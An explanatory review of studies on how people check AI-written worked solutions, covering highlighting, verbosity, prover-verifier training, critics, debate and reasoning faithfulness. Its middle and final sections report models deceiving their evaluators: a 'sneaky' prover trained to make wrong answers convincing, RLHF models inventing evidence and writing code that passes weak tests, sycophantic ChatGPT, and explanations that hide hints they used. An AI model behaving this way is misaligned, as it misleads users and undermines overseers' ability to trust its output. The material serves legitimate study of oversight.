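Highlighting made people about a quarter faster, but they missed 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlighting. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) fell only slightly, from about 1.4 to 1.1. Their response bias (c) rose from about 0.1 to 0.4, so the highlighting seems mainly to have made them more willing to say "correct".

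Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a benefit for correct answers and a harm for wrong ones. The evidence for the harm is stronger. If the two groups were about the same size, then given the reported variation between users, the 17-point drop on wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point gain on correct answers easily could be.

They also estimate that highlighting would improve people's overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. If their figures are accurate, this holds when more than about 75% of a model's answers are correct. If 90% are correct, highlighting would raise the share of right verdicts from 78% to 82%, because people would accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. Out of 100 answers, ten of them wrong, people would accept between four and five wrong answers instead of about three.

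The shirt problem shows how matching colours could mislead. The $80 and the 20% would each have the same colour in the problem and in step 1, which correctly suggests that both numbers come from the problem. But the mistake is in how the step combines them, which the colours don't show. A reader who sees everything match may feel they have checked the step.

Highlighting might work better for omissions. In the version where the customer also used a $4 voucher, the voucher would be coloured in the problem, but nothing in the solution would have that colour. The unmatched colour would give the reader a sign of the omission that plain text lacks, provided that the model recognised the voucher as a key fact.

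It is unclear why people did worse with highlighting here but better with Zhou and colleagues' formats, which also used colour. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues set no time limit and required participants to name the faulty step whenever they rejected a solution. Other features of their formats, such as showing the steps one at a time, may also have outweighed any harm from the colours. An experiment that added only colour to Zhou and colleagues' plain text, with the same instructions, would help distinguish between these explanations.

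### Shorter answers and constant doubt

Li and colleagues' statistics learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News. A later study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tried two changes to the wording of a chatbot for science and mathematics learners. One made its responses less verbose. The other made it express uncertainty in every response.

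Learners were better at detecting errors involving logical fallacies when the chatbot was less verbose. They did not use other resources more, so the improvement probably came from reading the responses rather than looking things up. The coactivation account of contradictions would predict this, since a learner who reaches a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premise is more likely to remember the premise if there are fewer sentences between them.

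Shorter answers are not always easier to check. An answer consisting only of "The original price was $96" has no steps to examine. A developer who wants readers to find errors should cut repetition and general remarks but keep the reasons for each step.

Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues suggest that the expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible and that learners need to stay engaged even when they stop using the chatbot.

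A warning that appears on every response can't help a learner decide which ones to doubt. Suppose a chatbot gets one response in ten wrong. If every response carries a warning, each still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the chatbot instead puts a warning on 80% of its wrong responses and 20% of its correct ones, a response with a warning has a 31% chance of being wrong, and one without has a chance of less than 3%, so the learner can tell which responses most need checking.

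Constant doubt can still be useful if learners trust the chatbot too much. But it would probably also make them adopt fewer correct answers, which could explain why it did not consistently improve learning. Like the earlier study, this one was quasi-experimental.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Besides changing a solution's display or style, developers can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at OpenAI.

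In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. As training continued, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. This suggests that models may also need training to write solutions that people can check.

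The researchers then trained two models together. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a much smaller model, predicts whether each one is correct. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover receives one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
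3. The new solutions join the mixture, and a new verifier learns from them.

Without the sneaky role, the prover could learn to write solutions that score well with the verifier but are no easier to check. A verifier trained on many convincing wrong solutions is less likely to accept them, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that differ from the wrong ones in some way the verifier can detect.

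Over the training rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had checked solutions during training. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

People also became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors grew subtler. These results come from a pilot study that the researchers say may have been flawed. If the results are right, they are a reason for some caution about the main finding. The helpful prover's later solutions were more often correct, so people could have become more accurate on them just by accepting more solutions, which would also make them worse at judging the sneaky prover's. To rule this out, researchers would need to report how often people accepted correct and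 incorrect solutions from the same prover.

The method also requires problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it only on school mathematics. But later work found the same tradeoff between correctness and readability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that a model trained mainly on whether its answers were correct wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made its reasoning more readable but slightly reduced its performance.

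Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to write readable solutions. One model would reason without having to be readable, and another would be trained to turn the result into a readable solution. Many current systems do something similar with a single model, which works through a problem at length before writing a shorter answer for the user.

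### Training on human approval

Developers often train AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually, a separate model learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and the main model then learns to produce answers that the separate model scores highly.

Training a model on human approval discourages the errors that people notice but not the ones they miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with a fairly standard version of the method. They trained two small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. People then judged output from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

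The training made people approve more answers, although it barely made the answers more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people became much more likely to accept its answer. In one version of the passage task, they accepted 41% of these wrong answers before training and 65% after. For programs, the acceptance rate rose from 30% to 48%. People spent at least as much time on the later output, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

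The trained model made different errors. On the passage task, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them. For example, a program for the shirt problem might calculate the original price as the sale price multiplied by one plus the discount. This gives the right answer when the discount is zero, so someone who tests only that case would accept the program.

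A lower hit rate after training isn't always bad for readers. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, of which people catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 30%. They catch 60 of the 100. If training removes 40 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, people catch only 24 of the remaining 60. Their hit rate falls from 60% to 40%, but they miss 36 errors instead of 40. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model made about as many errors as before, and people missed more of them.

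When the researchers rewarded a model for correctness instead of approval, its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding approval, not from training with rewards in general.

These were small models, and the people judging them had only three minutes for a question or ten for a program. Current models receive much more training on tasks with checkable answers. But training based on user approval still affects widely used systems. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the rewards that kept flattery in check. That case involved excessive agreement rather than hidden errors in solutions, but either can harm a student who submits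 a wrong solution.

### A second model's criticisms

A model can also help by criticising a solution. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some in summaries that other people had deliberately made misleading. Wen and colleagues single out this study because most research on AI assistance for human checkers has not tested it on misleading errors.

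In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues tested a critic model that looks for bugs in computer code. The critic caught more bugs than contractors who were paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

False criticisms add up when most solutions are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 solutions are flawed, and a critic objects to 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the correct ones. It will object to 40 flawed solutions and 190 correct ones, so a reader who believes every criticism will be wrong about more than four-fifths of them.

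A reader who can judge the criticisms will do better. If they accept 90% of the true criticisms and 30% of the false ones, they will reject 36 flawed solutions and only 57 correct ones. The contractors similarly removed many of the critic's false claims but few of its true ones.

Whether novices could do this is less certain. A criticism tells the reader where to look and why, so they no longer have to notice the faulty step. They still have to decide whether the criticism is right. Here are two that a critic might make of the $96 solution:

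- "Step 1 takes 20% of the sale price, but the shop took 20% off the original price."
- "Step 2 should subtract 16 from 80, because a discount makes the price lower."

The second criticism is false, but it could easily persuade someone who doesn't understand the problem. It gives an original price of $64, which is lower than the sale price, so a reader who tests the new answer will reject it. Readers may miss the error if they judge only how sensible each criticism sounds.

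The absence of criticism can also mislead readers. In the example above, the critic does not criticize ten flawed solutions, so a reader who relies on it has little reason to examine them. The critic may be especially likely to miss an error if the same model wrote the solution, since whatever caused the error could also affect the criticism.

Another approach is to show the reader arguments for both sides. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether factual claims were true. They were right 59% of the time when they saw only the claim, 74% when they also saw an explanation by ChatGPT, and 73% when they saw Wikipedia passages instead. They relied too much on wrong explanations. Showing them one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false reduced this reliance.

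Research on debate, in which two models argue for different answers, has had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues cite one study in which debate did not help people with limited time and another in which people judged answers better with debate than with a single adviser. They point out that most of this research used questions about stories, with arguments made up largely of quotations. The reader of a worked solution, by contrast, usually has all the steps already and needs help judging them.

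### A valid derivation and a faithful one

The steps that a model writes may not describe how it reached the answer, even though people often call them its "reasoning". A solution is valid if its steps establish the answer and faithful if they describe the process that actually produced the answer, and it can have either property without the other.

For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the process estimated the size of the sum and another worked out that it must end in 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That method is valid, but it isn't the one the model used.

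A solution can also be faithful but wrong, as when a model gets $96 for the shirt by taking 20% of the sale price and adding it back, and the solution shows those two steps.

A reader can check whether a solution is valid using the problem, the written steps and their own knowledge. For example, the addition method taught in school shows that 36 + 59 = 95 no matter who wrote it out or why. But reading the steps cannot establish whether they are faithful, because that depends on what happened inside the model. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legible solutions, which let someone verify the answer, from explanations of how the model reasoned.

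Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing the model's input. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert had chosen a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Someone who saw only one explanation could not have told that it left something out.

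A valid solution is enough for someone who wants the right answer to one problem, but faithfulness matters more for predicting how the model will do on others. A teacher who reads a valid solution to the shirt problem might conclude that the model can solve percentage problems in general. If the model had reproduced the answer from a similar problem and then generated suitable steps, it could fail when the numbers change. The teacher would learn more by giving it several new problems than by rereading the first solution.

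Making a solution easier to check can make it a less faithful account of how the model found the answer. When one model turns another's rough working into a readable proof, the proof is meant to justify the answer, so it may leave out false starts or replace the original method. Kirchner and colleagues preferred this approach to training a model to make its rough working look readable, partly because they worried that such training could encourage the model to hide its intentions.
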